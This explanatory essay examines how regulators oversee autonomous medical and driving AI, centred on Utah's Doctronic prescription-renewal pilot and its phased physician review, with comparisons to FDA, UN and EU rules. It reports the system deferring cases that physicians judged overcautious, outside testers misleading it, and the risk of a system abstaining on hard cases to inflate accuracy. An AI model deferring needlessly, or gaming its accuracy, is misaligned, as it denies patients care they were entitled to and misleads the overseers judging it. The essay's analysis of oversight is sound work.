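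The system has to send a request to a physician in any of these situations:

- Pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The information about the patient is contradictory.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug.
- The case falls outside clinical guidelines, or its complexity exceeds a "predetermined" safety threshold.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The agreement doesn't specify a value for the complexity threshold, so in practice Doctronic chooses it.

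Physicians check less of the system's work as it handles more patients:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires physician review for the first 250 patients in total. MedBound Times reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is only 1.3 patients per drug, so some drugs could reach phase two without a physician having checked a single renewal.

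The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins. Reaching 250 patients is therefore not enough, and officials must decide what counts as consistent safety.

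### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and deferred the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 31% of the deferrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, this comes to:

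| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Defer | Agreed | 193 |
| Defer | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

Nobody has shown that the 65 disputed renewals were errors or would have harmed anyone. The physician wanted more information before deciding, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed each case and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. That leaves about 22 in every 1,000 requests where neither did, and some of those patients may have been suitable for renewal once the results came back.

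The second review could only make the system look better, because it covered only the renewals the first physician had questioned. Second reviewers would probably have questioned some of the approved renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences between physicians, although two physicians can overlook the same problem.

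The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the company's system had gathered. If a patient did not mention a pregnancy, the reviewer would probably not know about it either. A high agreement rate is therefore good evidence that the system draws the conclusions a physician would draw from the same facts, but much weaker evidence that the drug was right for the patient.

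After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when someone deliberately tried to mislead the system. The Office had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases, so it had no robust evidence of them yet, and nobody can say whether the benefits of automated renewal outweigh the risks until it does.

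### The call to suspend the pilot

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The board argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose, have side effects or no longer benefit from the drug. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) also rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

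The state refused the next day, on the grounds that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about the risk in phase one, but it did not settle whether phase two would be safe. In May the board voted unanimously to ratify its letter and meet with the Office (Utah Medical Board minutes, 2026).

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, objected that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear, TechTarget reports. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at \$200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

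Mello also warned of "scope creep", where a company makes significant changes to a system after approval with less scrutiny than at the start. One such change is already under discussion, as Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could save physicians up to 87 decisions per 1,000 requests, but a less cautious system might also renew some of the 193 they wanted to see. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

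An agreement rate also doesn't measure what patients lose when they don't see a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* pointed out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups on other health problems. It also criticised the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The American College of Physicians wants independently validated evidence of safety before any renewals go out without prior review.

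The Office also proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures. A single "yes" would send the request to a physician, however confident the system was. The Office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list of drugs the system can renew. The state's slides say one drug has been removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) says two.

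In October 2026, nine months after the system's launch, physicians still had to approve every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). But Utah had decided to expand its testing of AI in healthcare. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports agreements with two large health systems and plans for oversight by third-party evaluators.

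### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the system's true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence:

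| Cases reviewed without an error | Upper limit on the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Finding no serious errors in phase one would therefore be consistent with about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients, if each makes one request. In phase two, those patients could collect their tablets before a physician reviewed the renewal. The true rate may be much lower, but if one renewal in 500 were seriously wrong, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 cases.

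The limit is higher for small groups. If 6% of the patients are women who might be pregnant, phase one would include about 15 such women, and finding no errors among them would only rule out an error rate above 18%. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1% in each of the nine drug classes, physicians would need to review 299 renewals per class, or 2,691 in total, without finding an error.

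A sample of 250 patients may include fewer than 250 renewals. If each patient makes one request and the system recommends renewal for 72%, reviewers have only 180 renewals to check, which raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.7%. Reviewers can also miss errors. If they catch 80% of them, finding none in 250 renewals gives an upper limit of about 1.5%.

A longer first phase would mostly take up physicians' time, since physicians would still review each renewal before the patient got the tablets. If Utah wants evidence that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000, it should keep that review for about 3,000 renewals.

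### Pass marks and demotion

Utah has set a pass mark for a newer pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before it can advance. It must also miss no "hard stops", which are patients who do not qualify for the drug and must be referred to a physician immediately. HealthDay reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. They then check at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the medical board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

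Doctronic's 91% agreement would fail this test, but it would pass with 97% if renewals accepted by either of two physicians counted as agreement. A regulator that sets a pass mark therefore also has to say how to count disagreements.

With 100 patients, the result also depends heavily on luck. If each patient receives one prescription, an app that agrees with physicians 93% of the time in the long run would reach 95% in the first phase about 29% of the time, while an app with a long-run rate of 96% would fall short of 95% about 21% of the time.

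Few patients will test the rule about hard stops, although it sounds stricter. If five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the app catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. Nolla could also test the app on 299 simulated patients with hard stops. If the app caught them all, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 1%, although real patients may describe their conditions less clearly.

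A staged system also needs a rule for taking authority away. The Doctronic agreement lets the Office end the pilot at any time, but sets no number of errors that would return the system to an earlier phase. Suppose physicians in phase three review 100 renewals a month, and two serious errors in one month would restore review before issue. If the true error rate rose to 2%, this rule would restore that review within a month about 60% of the time. At a rate of 0.2%, it would do so unnecessarily in fewer than one month in 50.

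By phase three, a 5% sample would on average miss 19 of every 20 errors. Changes to the system also make its earlier record less useful. If Doctronic retunes its system to defer less often, physicians should review the newly approved kinds of renewal in advance until those have their own record.

Utah's gates mostly follow the second view, which sets a limit on errors, although the Doctronic agreement does not state that limit. Phase one also resembles the fifth view, because the system acts only with a physician's approval while it builds up precedents. The third view would require the state to compare the system's error rate with that of ordinary physicians on the same requests. How often the system and physicians agree does not show which is right when they differ.

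### Minimum accuracy for eye screening

The FDA set its requirements for IDx-DR before the system went on sale, authorising it in April 2018. IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, in photographs that staff take at an ordinary clinic. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, and staff can take new ones or refer the patient.

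Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues tested it in a trial with 900 participants at ten primary-care sites. They set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system detected 173 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87.4% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of 621 people without it (89.5% specificity).

Both results were above the targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the trial did not prove that the true sensitivity is above 85%. At the observed rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would find 87 of them, miss 13 and refer about 95 people without it. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so most missed patients get another chance to be diagnosed a year later. A similar miss rate would be much harder to accept for a condition that could kill within weeks.

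A company could make its system look more accurate by having it reject difficult photographs, so the trial also measured the share of participants who received a result, which was about 96%. The FDA's approach follows the second view. It sets separate limits for the two kinds of error and refers the case to a person when the system abstains.

The FDA has since cleared other systems that screen for the same disease without a clinician, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. In July 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, proposed moving retinal AI to a new payment track for software in 2027, according to Holland & Knight. The FDA has also addressed part of Mello's worry about scope creep. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

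### A required fallback for automated cars

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, reflects the fourth view. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When such a system reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on.

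The regulation sets numerical limits for the fallback instead of a confidence threshold. The fallback manoeuvre normally starts no earlier than ten seconds after the system asks the driver to take over, and the system should brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car travels about 360 m in those ten seconds and another 160 m while braking. The system must therefore be able to drive safely for about half a kilometre after the request. If a collision is imminent, it must react at once and may brake harder.

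These requirements do not guarantee a safe place to stop. A car that stops in its lane can still block traffic, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. Besides the fallback, the regulation requires that the system not cause collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. This comparison with a human driver comes from the third view.

### Duties of oversight in the EU

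The EU AI Act sets duties for many high-risk uses, so it has no single performance threshold for them all. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

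Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which the developer must declare in the instructions. Developers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. The developer of a renewal service would have to state an error rate, but the article does not specify whether 1% would be acceptable.

Article 14 is closest to the fifth view, because it keeps a person able to correct a system when its developers may have misunderstood its goal or dangers. Article 15 adopts fail-safe design from the fourth view but doesn't require proof that the fallback works. Both articles depend on details that someone still has to supply. For example, a physician can overrule a renewal only if she has time to read it.

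These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers have until then to decide what accuracy to declare, and the companies that use their systems have until then to find people with the time and training to oversee them.
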